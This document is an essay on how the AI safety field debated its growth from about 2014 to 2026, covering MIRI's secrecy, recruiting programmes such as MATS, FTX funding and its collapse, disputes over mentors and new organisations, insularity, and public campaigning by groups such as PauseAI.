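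Bostrom did not explain how to tell sincere applicants from ambitious ones, or give examples of fields that money or status had spoiled. His argument depends on early members having a lasting influence because they choose people like themselves, which would make their mistakes last too. Karnofsky worried that he was in an "echo chamber", where his closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced his belief that AI risk was important. A group that selects people who care about safety could easily end up with people who already agree with it.

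According to the EA Forum's page on movement growth, a fast-growing movement may take in many people with one particular interest, who then slowly turn the whole movement towards it, even without bad motives.

### Starting a race

People who warn that AI could become enormously powerful also alert governments and companies to how much they might gain by building it first. Dewey came close to making this point in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to effective altruists. He used the term "strategic risks" for dangers that arise from how powerful people and institutions react to the prospect of advanced AI. He explained that anyone who expects AI to determine most of the future will see an opportunity to gain influence. He thought effective altruists had paid too little attention to these risks.

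It is harder to show that fear of a race made anyone recruit fewer people. Karnofsky wrote that institutions racing to deploy powerful systems might take too few precautions, but he listed this among the dangers of AI itself, not among the ways publicity could backfire. Bostrom saw a reason to want wider awareness, because a formal worldwide agreement looked hard to reach until many more people took superintelligence seriously. He thought governments and companies might agree to cooperate if they did so early, while nobody knew who would win, but also that a joint project might speed up AI and so make the world less safe. For the time being, he proposed that everyone adopt a norm that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

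Fear of speeding up AI had a clearer effect on what researchers published. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares said the results might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower limits in place of single numbers. It controls rounding errors but doesn't make a computer any faster, and he thought everyone should have ideas of that kind. But the results might also be like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning, and publishing them might then help people build powerful AI sooner. Soares did not think anyone could tell the two kinds apart in advance.

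Soares also gave more practical reasons. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided whole areas of thought because an idea might be dangerous to publish. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that his half-finished ideas were much use to them. He expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, making it harder for MIRI to attract and assess new researchers, raise money and get useful criticism.

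### Few places for newcomers

MIRI was selective, but it wanted to grow. In 2017 it set a goal of hiring ten research staff during 2018 and 2019, and by late 2018 it had added two. Until then it had only known how to use an unusual kind of mathematician whose taste in research closely matched its own. Its newer work involved building software, so it could also use good engineers. Soares asked for programmers as capable as the better ones at Google, but didn't require a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience.

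MIRI recruited partly through a workshop lasting four or five days, which it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes a mixture of thinking techniques, forecasting and discussion of where the technical problems lie. Anyone could apply or nominate a friend, but a single MIRI recruiter, Buck Shlegeris, admitted only people he judged probably good enough for MIRI to hire. There were about nine workshops a year from February 2018, and later ones had about 15 participants each, or roughly 135 places a year. The organisers also hoped that some participants would go on to do safety research elsewhere. In *AIRCS Workshop*, an applicant whom MIRI turned down recalled staff talking on the last night about how hard it was to find good recruits, while the applicant was still waiting for an answer.

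Soares had another reason to think a small group could be enough. He expected that researchers would have to work through their confusions about AI in sequence, because some would make sense only after others were resolved. He also believed that advances of this kind usually came from small communities and spread quickly once the ideas were clear. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations that any physicist could use.

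People who wrote about recruitment in these years rarely mentioned a shortage of mentors, which later became a common argument. But there can't have been many mentors. Soares counted four teams worldwide dedicated to technical work on making AI do what people intend: MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was shorter of senior staff time than of money, and that he knew of few projects in the area that were ready to fund.

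He still wanted the field to grow. He wrote that much of Open Philanthropy's near-term aim was to increase the number of people thinking about the risks, especially people with strong technical backgrounds. He planned to fund fellowships for this and thought a larger field could be valuable even if the first research proved useless. Dewey, who worked with him, was less sure that growth was the right strategy, but pointed out that growth at least gave them something to measure.

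### From outreach to caution

The Centre for Effective Altruism and MIRI both became more cautious during these years, so the common story is also wrong about part of the order. The Centre had used the mass media heavily before it adopted the fidelity model. By Soares's account, MIRI had always done much more outreach than a typical mathematics research group. It cut back partly because it needed publicity less. Money was easier to raise than before the Puerto Rico meeting, and other people were now doing outreach.

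Soares wrote that outreach, persuasion and field-building made up a large majority of the world's research activity motivated by AI safety. He gave no figures, and he used a broad definition that included researchers who chose technical problems partly to draw others in. But he had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since he agreed that "well-targeted outreach efforts can be highly valuable" and was only arguing that MIRI was better at research. If he was even roughly right, MIRI was unusual in 2018 in not focusing on outreach.

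Bostrom, too, came to think the field had enough attention. In an interview published as *Letter from Utopia*, he said that many people now took the problem seriously, including some researchers and funders. The next task, he said, was to recruit some very bright researchers and make sure the technical work went in the right direction.

By 2020 effective altruists disagreed openly about how cautiously to grow. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020) collected replies from unnamed people whose work the organisation admired. They were discussing effective altruism as a whole, and it is unclear how typical their views were. One wanted the movement to reach everyone, or at least every philanthropist, and thought it was a mistake that its main conference was smaller than it had been four years earlier. Another wanted to improve the culture first, because people who weren't working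 on short AI timelines could feel "basically worth nothing", and worried that growth would make jobs in the movement even harder to get. A third suggested recruiting people with more varied ways of thinking, since young, nerdy philosophers were not very good at persuading anyone else.

Even selective recruitment left room for the movement to grow much larger. One contributor opposed a mass movement like environmentalism and wanted to recruit people who were in the top 10% for altruism and the top 1% for performance in their field. If those two qualities are unrelated, one person in a thousand has both, which is several million people worldwide. The movement had a few thousand members at the time, and the contributor thought it should be growing a bit faster.

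Another contributor thought the answer depended on when advanced AI would arrive. If it was coming soon, effective altruists probably shouldn't try to build a mass movement, because they had limited time and their publicity would be misleading. They were unlikely to tell the public that many of the movement's leaders expected the world as we know it to end within ten years. If advanced AI was further off, a mass movement was the right goal, because movements that don't pass on their ideas and skills to younger people tend to die out. The contributor was glad that the movement had switched from growing as fast as possible to growing carefully, but had begun to wonder whether it should move slightly back toward faster growth.

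## What drove the calls to expand in 2021 and 2022, and who objected?

In 2021 and 2022, people who wanted the field to grow faster got the money to try. They set up courses, bootcamps and fellowships, which soon attracted many more capable people than the field could employ.

### Money, forecasts and a small headcount

Much of the new money came from a cryptocurrency fortune. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had founded the exchange FTX, opened the FTX Future Fund with several colleagues in February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term future. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million through 262 grants and investments, although AI was only one of its causes. FTX also invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

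Open Philanthropy had given more in total, but over a much longer time. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's grants to AI safety research at $336 million.

Forecasters were also starting to expect powerful AI sooner. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world roughly as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, which left about 18 years to prepare instead of 30. By Ord's 2014 reasoning, having less time was a reason to do more research immediately, because recruiting pays off slowly. But anyone who thought the field was far too small to finish the work could see the shorter timeline as a reason to recruit faster.

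The field was small. Estimates from 2022 put it at 300 to 400 people in total. Kat Woods, of the non-profit Nonlinear, counted about 150 full-time technical researchers, up from about five a decade earlier.

### Courses, bootcamps and MATS

An online course was the easiest programme to expand. An effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, ran the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, which later became BlueDot Impact. Participants read set texts and discussed them in small groups, so the organisers could add groups without taking much time from senior researchers.

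Redwood Research's MLAB bootcamp taught machine-learning engineering to people who wanted to work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Someone trying to expand the field's training in 2022 reported that MLAB had accepted about 30 of 500 applicants, and that AI Safety Camp, where newcomers try out research projects, had accepted 40 of 200.

MATS was harder to expand because every participant needed a mentor. Its pilot had five participants, all from the Cambridge course, who spent six weeks in a part-time online reading group and then two months on research projects. One participant, Ryan Kidd, a physicist from Australia, advised the organisers on running the programme. They invited him to help with the next round, and he now leads MATS with Christian Smith. The fifth round, in the winter of 2023 to 2024, had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, as Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues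 reported for MATS. BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* gives a more recent figure of 175 fellows.

Newcomers also needed somewhere to meet. In August 2021 Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened offices in Berkeley, California, for people working on existential risk. About 500 to 600 people used them over the next year and a half, including guests and people who came for parties. According to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. Lightcone also ran a workshop that winter, and Kidd later wrote that without it he would probably have struggled to make the contacts that helped MATS grow.

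Kidd remembered the summer of 2022 as a time when "everyone was getting their project funded". In an interview for the podcast Into AI Safety, he said people had called it the summer of love. Many newcomers moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, but few found jobs. Kidd thought they had come about two years too soon.

### Calls for thousands of researchers

Woods made one of the strongest public cases for growth in 2022. She had been at a retreat where, by her joking account, the researchers all thought that most or all AI safety research was useless. She considered this pessimism premature because important scientific problems usually took thousands of people decades to solve, and only about 150 people had tried to solve AI safety. She thought the field probably needed tens of thousands of researchers for several decades, and that one of the newcomers might be a year away from the crucial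 idea.

Peter Park, a behavioural-science researcher at Harvard, went further and proposed recruiting people out of capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful) until most of the world's AI research was about safety. Recruiters would talk to researchers one at a time, test which arguments worked, and train newcomers to mentor more newcomers. They would also try to make safety work more prestigious, so that it might attract recruits even if it could not match the salaries in capabilities research. Park compared capabilities research to working for an oil company, which pays well but carries little prestige.

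Park emailed a reader for advice, who replied publicly so that others Park consulted could refer to the answer. The reader pointed out that more than 10,000 people had attended a single machine-learning conference in 2019, and that including engineers would bring the number of possible recruits into the hundreds of thousands. In the reader's view, talking to them all would take at least that many hours from people who could otherwise do research or approach a more receptive audience. Some prominent AI researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments and still disagreed. Those approached might also find an organised campaign to convert people in private strange or unethical, and telling many people how powerful AI could become might encourage some to race to build it.

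The reader also had a mathematical objection. Suppose that each doubling of the effort in a field produces the same amount of progress, and that 300 people work on safety while 30,000 work on capabilities. Persuading 300 capabilities researchers to switch doubles the safety field but shrinks the capabilities field by only 1%, so almost all the benefit comes from adding safety researchers rather than slowing capabilities. By this reasoning, recruiters should look for whoever would produce the most good safety research, and that might be students.

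One of Park's collaborators answered that fewer than 1,000 people, at a few companies and universities, did most of the work that mattered for general AI. The reader agreed that this made the plan more feasible and that it might be worth trying, but still doubted that better arguments would be enough, since companies paid these researchers well for work they enjoyed.

They also disagreed about whether newcomers would have anything to do. The reader thought AI safety could not yet take in many people, because mentors were scarce and nobody had a clear enough idea of which research was needed. Park had also noticed the shortage of mentors, but he wanted to expand training, because he had heard of talented people waiting a long time for it and was afraid they would lose interest.

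### Objections to rapid growth

Woods's call for tens of thousands of researchers drew a similar reply. One reader wrote that many of the people most likely to make progress on alignment were "busy dealing with all the newcomers to the field". The reader had interviewed leading researchers and reported that they often complained, though not all did, that their working environment was getting worse as more people with less background joined.

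The reader also doubted that a larger field would try more ideas. Newcomers to alignment needed guidance and wanted to belong to a community, so they would probably copy established researchers. The reader compared this to COVID-19, when governments around the world had mostly adopted the same policies and none had allowed trials that deliberately infected volunteers to test vaccines. The reader also argued that companies were often more inventive when they were small, and that FTX, which went bankrupt later that year, would have done worse with 10,000 employees.

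Woods replied that 10,000 researchers could work alone or in hundreds of separate organisations, each dealing with no more people than researchers already did. She thought it would be surprising if 150 were the best number. She agreed that the field couldn't make good use of 10,000 people yet, but saw this as a problem to work on. The reader did not expect separate organisations to solve it. Start-ups can roughly judge their success by how much money they make, but alignment has no simple measure of success, so thousands of people might work towards a poor substitute for one.

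A third participant thought the field was already producing many new research groups and agendas. The reader accepted that there were many new groups, but thought nearly all their agendas were at least five years old. Neither counted agendas systematically, and the number of new ones depends on how different an idea must be to count as new.

Another objection came from a 2022 memo that Kidd (2025) calls influential in *AI safety undervalues founders*. According to Kidd, the memo opposed "mass movement building", which here meant recruiting many aspiring researchers, because it would lower the quality of the field. He gives no more of the memo's reasoning. He thinks funders have held back the growth of new organisations, sometimes deliberately, and points out that the leading AI companies grew two- or threefold a year after 2022 without seeming to worry about dilution. But those companies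 could judge new staff partly by whether their products improved and sold, while alignment researchers had much less evidence for judging newcomers.

Some critics worried more about the people doing the recruiting than about those being recruited. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes a growing number of university clubs, retreats and workshops in 2022 and 2023. Many of the organizers were not experts in AI safety or machine learning. Because they wanted to bring people into the field, they had a reason to care more about whether an argument was persuasive than whether it was sound.

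### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022 FTX could not pay customers who rushed to withdraw their money, and it filed for bankruptcy within days. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Grants already paid were also at some risk, because the managers of a bankrupt company can try to recover money it gave away. FTX's new managers later investigated $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

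Cotra had started making technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy that same month. She spent her first few months working full time on applications from people who had lost FTX money, most of them academics leading research groups. In September 2023 she was still the only person at Open Philanthropy whose main job was funding technical safety research. She had put off inviting open applications because she could not have kept up with them. Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety, so part of the field was short of people to assess grants, as Karnofsky had also found in 2016.

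Applicants mostly saw this as a shortage of money. One person wrote in 2023 that the Center for AI Safety had stopped hiring because it lacked funding, and that FAR.AI, another research group, could afford to hire only one research engineer in the next few months. Fewer than half of the latest MATS scholars had received grants for independent research. The writer later became less sure that this proved a funding shortage, because it was unclear how much good these organisations did. A reader added that independent research is hard for beginners, so funders may have been right to reject some scholars.

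A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said the two biggest constraints were money and strategic vision. Even if the fund's income doubled, the manager expected it to support more independent researchers and existing grantees before most new organisations.

MATS had never taken FTX money, and Kidd thinks it is one of the few projects from that summer to survive. He also credits the way it chose mentors. MATS set up a selection committee of the same kind of experts Open Philanthropy consulted about its own grants. Open Philanthropy liked the system and gave MATS more money over time. This made MATS's funding more secure, but it also meant Open Philanthropy and MATS relied on similar people to judge which research was worth doing.

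Lightcone, which had received FTX money, closed its Berkeley offices at the end of March 2023. Its leaders, Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, had explained the decision to the offices' users in January, in messages that Lightcone published as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Money was one reason, but they also doubted how much good the community was doing, partly because they thought many people in alignment found it hard to think clearly in the social environment around the field.

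These doubts reached people trying to start new programmes. In March 2023 Peter Slattery, who was considering a career in building the AI safety movement, asked for advice in *Please help me sense-check my assumptions*. A reader warned him that organisers who measure success by the number of people they bring in can easily do harm without noticing. Slattery took the warning seriously, but suspected that Habryka and Pace were mostly thinking of recruitment with little supervision. He wanted to include work that didn't involve recruitment, such as helping existing researchers coordinate, and to ask experts which projects they supported. The reader doubted that a survey would help, because the experts Slattery chose might be making AI more dangerous.

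### Kidd's defence of MATS

In May 2023, Kidd's *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* answered three criticisms of programmes like his: that they trained more people than the field could employ, helped speed up AI development, and filled the field with naive people who deferred too much to others. He called these concerns real and important.

Kidd's best evidence on jobs was that three former scholars had started groups that were hiring other people: a team at MIRI, Leap Labs and Apollo Research. He also expected public interest in AI to bring new organisations and funders into the field, and wanted competent safety researchers to join them early. Some scholars needed longer than two months to show what they could do, so MATS offered the option of four more months. Scholars who went back to a university or company could still do more alignment work than before, or gain skills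 they would use in the field later.

Only the three new groups already existed. The rest was a forecast, which may not have comforted a scholar without a job or a grant. Later figures are more encouraging. In late 2025 Kidd said that 80% of MATS alumni were working on AI safety and about 10% had founded something. These are MATS's own figures, and they cover later cohorts who finished when more money was available, so they don't show how long the class of 2022 had to wait for a job or a grant.

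To discourage deference, MATS asked scholars to treat their projects as their own. One month into the in-person part of the programme, each scholar had to write a plan explaining which danger the project addressed, how it was meant to reduce that danger, and what the scholar would produce by when. MATS invited speakers who disagreed with one another and housed scholars with people from other research groups. It told scholars to "download but don't defer", that is, to learn how their mentor thought without assuming the mentor was right. Several scholars had changed mentors partway through because their research interests had diverged.

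A reader pointed out that naivety and deference need opposite remedies. Inexperienced people often pick up bad ideas from one another because they learn too little from experts, so telling them not to defer could make the field more naive. The reader wanted more mentors who were willing to teach. Kidd agreed about the mentors and said MATS generally did not take scholars without a mentor. He had also written in his original post that scholars spent far more time with each other than with their mentors. He meant this as a protection against deference, but it is also the situation that worried the reader.

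### Research leads as the bottleneck

Three days later Kidd made a more ambitious case for growth in a memo, *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023), which argues that the field should pursue more lines of research at once. If powerful AI was coming soon, the existing teams might not have time to finish enough work one step at a time. Nobody knew which approach would succeed, so the field needed several that were unlikely to fail for the same reason. New funders were also arriving, and they would hire less suitable project leaders if nobody better was available. Soares had argued in 2018 that researchers would have to clear up many of their confusions one after another, which is a reason to expect less from adding teams.

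Kidd thought the field should grow by adding small groups rather than by making existing organisations very large, because an organisation that outgrows its research managers loses its focus. Each new group would need a research lead who could choose a direction and supervise other people, and Kidd considered leads much scarcer than engineers and other research staff. MLAB and similar bootcamps could train engineers in large numbers because they relied on machine-learning tutors, who were easy to find. A lead also had to understand how a project might reduce the danger from AI and adapt as AI changed, and alignment offered few clear results to learn from.

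His evidence was a handful of cases. Redwood had shrunk partly because it could not hire or train enough research managers. Few new alignment organisations had appeared, although a huge number of people were interested. Anthropic was hiring quickly but its safety teams were still small, though that could just as easily reflect the company's priorities. The most telling case was MIRI, which had not hired anyone for a long time and then took on five people as soon as one MATS alumnus arrived to lead them. This fits a shortage of leads, but it happened only once.

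Kidd proposed mentoring as the remedy. A good mentor can give quick feedback, steer a beginner away from predictable mistakes and pass on unwritten knowledge. He thought beginners should also work alongside other beginners with different skills and opinions. Some MATS scholars had published useful criticisms of their mentors' research, which he took as a sign that mentoring did not have to produce followers.

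The weakness of this plan is that mentoring takes up the time of leads, who are already scarce. Suppose a lead spends a fifth of their time for two years mentoring one scholar. If every scholar becomes a lead, each new lead takes 0.4 years of an existing lead's time. If only one in ten does, each new lead takes four years. Kidd's memo has no estimate of how often mentoring produces a lead, so it can't show how quickly the field could grow this way.

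### Hobbhahn's case for more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn had recently founded Apollo Research, one of the three groups Kidd mentioned. In September 2023 he argued that the field needed many more organisations, because the existing ones were turning away people who could help. Apollo was in the middle of its first large hiring round, and he thought its applicants alone could staff a handful of new groups. Some of them already worked at leading technology companies or could have done so. He had also seen bootcamps, MATS and the big AI companies reject people he would have accepted.

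Hobbhahn guessed that two to twenty times as many people could contribute as there were places. The lower figure was for people who could do useful work within a month of being hired, and the higher one was for people who would need up to half a year and good mentoring. He had no solid method and hoped somebody would make a better estimate. Independent research was not much of an alternative, because people with families or established careers rarely wanted to depend on short grants.

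Hobbhahn also worked backwards from the size of the problem. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo programme about 400,000. If alignment was about as hard, a field of 100 to 500 people would have to grow roughly a thousandfold. Doing so by 2040, Cotra's date, would mean growing tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected powerful AI by 2033 or earlier and wanted most of the growth to come first, so he favoured growing tenfold every two years. At that rate, a field of 300 people in 2023 would have reached 3,000 in 2025 and would reach 30,000 in 2027. McAleese's count for 2025 was about 1,100. The argument depends mostly on the comparison with the Manhattan Project, which is loose because most of that project's workers built and ran factories.

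Critics had said the field was short of good research agendas and people to lead them. Hobbhahn agreed that leadership was hard but thought people could learn it by doing it. A new group could spend its first year repeating other people's experiments, extending their work or taking on projects that larger organisations had no time for. Junior researchers who had managed people elsewhere might already make good mentors. Many of the best mentors worked at big AI companies, which paid them well and gave them little reason to teach outsiders.

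Hobbhahn thought little would be lost if a new group failed. If it closed after a year, its staff would have learned something and could look for work elsewhere, and many of them would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. He proposed that funders offer groups of up to five people standard packages of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year. He considered Redwood mostly a success, even though it had recently become smaller, because it had trained many talented researchers. Kidd had used the same organisation to show that the field lacked managers.

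Cotra replied that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund more work, possibly including new organisations, but that anyone who followed Hobbhahn's advice might still find it hard to raise money. In Open Philanthropy's experience, new organisations with young, inexperienced founders often ran into complications that grants to academics or individuals did not. It therefore set a higher standard for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's training. These grants also took a lot of staff time to investigate, and her team had very little. This suggests that failure was a greater burden on funders than Hobbhahn had allowed.

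Another reader asked why people who could found an organisation shouldn't become managers at an existing one, since large organisations add more jobs than small ones when both grow by the same percentage. Hobbhahn answered that existing groups were hiring too slowly for a new manager to build a team, and that they might not want someone with a different research agenda. He still advised most people to stay where they were.

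### What the surplus of applicants shows

By 2023 nearly everyone in the debate agreed that capable people were failing to find places in the field, but they disagreed about what to do because they explained the problem differently. The field was short of absorptive capacity, which is the number of newcomers a field can supervise, employ and use well at a given time.

Suppose a field has 100 research leads who can each supervise four people, and 1,200 applicants who could do useful work. It can take 400 and has to turn away 800. A campaign that attracts another 200 good applicants would add 200 rejections and give the leads more applications to read, while training ten more leads would create 40 places. Critics of mass recruitment were right that the campaign would be a waste in the short run, but Hobbhahn was also right that turning away the 800 was a waste and that the field could do more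 if somebody employed them.

Hobbhahn's own range is consistent with both explanations. If people can do useful work within a month, they mainly need an employer with money to pay them, so a new organisation would help. If they need half a year of good mentoring, they depend on the research leads whom Kidd thought were in short supply. A new organisation helps this larger group only if it brings its own research lead, or if Hobbhahn is right that junior people can learn to lead by trying. Nobody measured how many applicants belonged to each group. Both men acknowledged in their writing that they had an interest in the answer. Kidd ran a mentoring programme and recommended mentoring, and Hobbhahn had founded an organisation and recommended founding organisations.

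Recruiting may still be worthwhile when there are already more applicants than places. If one applicant in a hundred could become an excellent research lead, a wider search would find more of them, and that might justify turning away the other 99. This depends on how easily organisers can recognise the right person and how serious the downsides of rejecting the rest are. Kidd thinks organisers can handle the problem through selection, but Habryka disputed this in 2025. Training also takes time, so the number of places today is a poor guide to how many people the field will be able to use in three years.

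The surplus of applicants persisted. MATS accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to figures Kidd gave in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*. He reported that fellow applications were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. At those rates, the number of applicants per working researcher doubles about every two years. Kidd wants the field to be 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year. Mentors may be less scarce than they were in 2023, since applications to mentor at MATS were growing fastest of all, at 2.2-fold a year, and MATS was accepting only 27% of them by winter 2026.

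## What changed when AI risk became a mainstream concern?

Before 2023, few outsiders asked about AI safety, so groups in the field could mostly decide how much publicity they got. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, described a field that had hardly considered asking the world to slow down. People told Grace that it was practically impossible to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone the public, and that campaigning would antagonise friends at AI companies whose goodwill the field needed. Grace thought this was a double standard, because the same people were happy to attempt extremely ambitious technical research. She listed valuable technologies that societies had held back, including nuclear power and human cloning. Her suggestions included going on television, writing opinion pieces and organising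 people who were already worried.

Within months the field no longer had much choice about how fast to grow. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and many leading researchers signed a short statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In October President Biden signed an executive order with transparency requirements for AI companies. In November the British government set up an AI safety institute, and other countries soon did the same, so governments were now hiring safety researchers themselves.

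The attention also exposed disagreements. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports that the pause letter drew strong criticism from people who worked on AI policy and revealed a growing conflict between those most worried about AI's existing harms and those most worried about future ones. Even supporters of the letter wanted different things. When effective altruists held an online debate about pausing AI later that year, the organisers could not find anyone to argue for a six-month pause. According to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the field has since split between people who want their own company or country to build superintelligence safely before anyone else does and people who don't want anyone to race towards it.

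### What 17 experts regretted

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, as AI risk was becoming a mainstream concern. McLean looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, preferred senior ones, and took those he could easily reach. All of them thought the idea that AI could cause an existential catastrophe had at least some merit. Several criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. The last question was whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes.

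| Mistake | Respondents who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | 5 |
| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
| Underestimating public opinion and government policy | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause | 3 |

These are minimum numbers, because not every subject came up in every interview. McLean asked readers to take his findings lightly, and a sample this small can't show how common each opinion was in the field.

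The complaints about insularity concerned several groups of outsiders. Two respondents thought safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss people who study racism, sexism and concentrated power in AI. Adam Gleave, who founded the research group FAR.AI, pointed out that both camps wanted independent audits and more testing before release. Two others wanted more contact with universities, partly because researchers who publish only on LessWrong get less peer review and miss talent in mainstream machine learning. Another two said that computer scientists undervalued other disciplines. Two complained that jargon such as "p(doom)", someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, can make the community sound like a cult.

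Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, suspected that the insularity was deliberate. She recalled people in the field complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were joining and that it was less fun than before. Critics of rapid growth had reported similar complaints from senior researchers in 2022, but took them as a reason for the field to grow more slowly.

Respondents disagreed about how to talk to the public. Four thought some advocates put people off with extreme or strange views, while David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, thought the field was too timid about saying AI might take over. Ben Cottier regretted that the community hadn't prepared clearer arguments and better answers to objections before AI risk became widely known.

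Richard Ngo, who was working at OpenAI in 2023, told McLean that the field looked power-seeking because it raised large sums, sought influence in companies and governments, kept secrets, gave jobs to people who shared its concerns and recruited high school students. He said outsiders could not easily tell whether the motive was safety or power. He thought the field would do better to earn trust by being open and competent.

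### What insularity costs

A later article, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, helps explain how the field became so closed. It describes a community that left universities largely for speed. Transformer is a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it belongs to the network it was writing about. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Many researchers post their work on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum instead. To join the Alignment Forum, they have to win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

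Hiring can work in a similar way. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for a small research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". Hiring acquaintances saves time, but a field that grows this way will keep recruiting the same sort of people.

Some of the drawbacks are visible in the research. Specialists in language processing complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability kept reinventing existing methods because they ignored the academic literature. Another group of researchers compared studies of AI scheming to attempts some fifty years ago to teach apes language. They feared that a small, overlapping set of authors, who all expected dangerous AI soon, would read too much into ambiguous behaviour. These critics took the risk seriously and wanted better experiments.

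Nobody has measured how much more outside review would improve the work. Conferences also have problems, including overworked reviewers who hand papers to ChatGPT. The gap between AI safety and universities also seems to be shrinking, judging by the rise in safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences. Krueger said that until quite recently most academics had considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called safety a very hot topic among students.

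In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that years of private advocacy had left a space in politics for lobbyists, populists and violent individuals to fill. It quoted a former Biden official who told Politico that Silicon Valley regards effective altruists as almost as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme that trains video makers to explain AI safety, said most other people have no idea who effective altruists are. Singh also thought the field's lack of diversity made its solutions worse, but acknowledged that no figures showed a broader membership would make regulation easier to pass. He complained that people in the field wanted proof before they would try anything.

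### The case for organising the public

In 2022 "movement building" meant recruiting aspiring researchers, but by 2025 it often meant organising the general public. Supporters of public organising argued that private advocacy was slow and its victories did not last. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that the Trump administration cancelled Biden's executive order and that the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. In August 2025 AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes candidates who want stricter AI rules. Safety advocates could not expect to outspend it, but polls suggested they might have more voters on their side.

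Around June 2026, Da Rui and Fournes, two leaders of PauseAI, a separate organisation from Elmore's, set out the argument in detail in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They imagine an expert who gives a member of the European Parliament an excellent briefing. The politician more or less believes it but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting a powerful industry and no voter has ever mentioned the subject. The same briefing might have led to action if she had been hearing from worried constituents for six months. Da Rui and Fournes say that Saskia Bricmont, a real member of the Parliament, told them at a conference in Brussels that she agreed with them but needed more public support.

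Da Rui and Fournes's plan for growth depends on organisers who train other organisers. They cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely than those who didn't to know other participants and to have organised before. Da Rui and Fournes therefore expect personal contact to produce more committed members than advertising. Vaughan had also preferred personal contact, but on the grounds that it conveyed ideas more accurately.

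PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries and had spent less than $600,000 since 2023. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, and its French branch had more than a hundred paying members. In February 2026 it helped organise a march of about 300 people in London, the largest AI safety protest up to then. Newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in, a problem the research field shared. Fournes was more than 80% confident that with ten times the resources PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years. PauseAI was asking for donations, and its best evidence was of activity (emails sent, politicians briefed, conferences held) rather than changes in the law.

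Politicians will sometimes listen without a mass movement. By May 2026 ControlAI, another campaign group, had persuaded 125 British parliamentarians to support a statement, mostly by contacting them without an introduction and then meeting them. Signing a statement is much easier than voting to restrict a rich industry, though. Fournes later conceded that it would be too strong to say politicians never act without public pressure, but thought a lasting international treaty would require it.

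Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also turned to the public, though Soares had explained in 2018 why MIRI was doing less outreach. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence for general readers, and Soares toured to promote it. PauseAI thought the launch might be the biggest moment for awareness of the risk since the pause letter. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and in March Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco. Yudkowsky's writing had already led at least one reader to become an organiser. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 article by Yudkowsky in *Time*. He now runs a non-profit that explains the danger to people outside the field.

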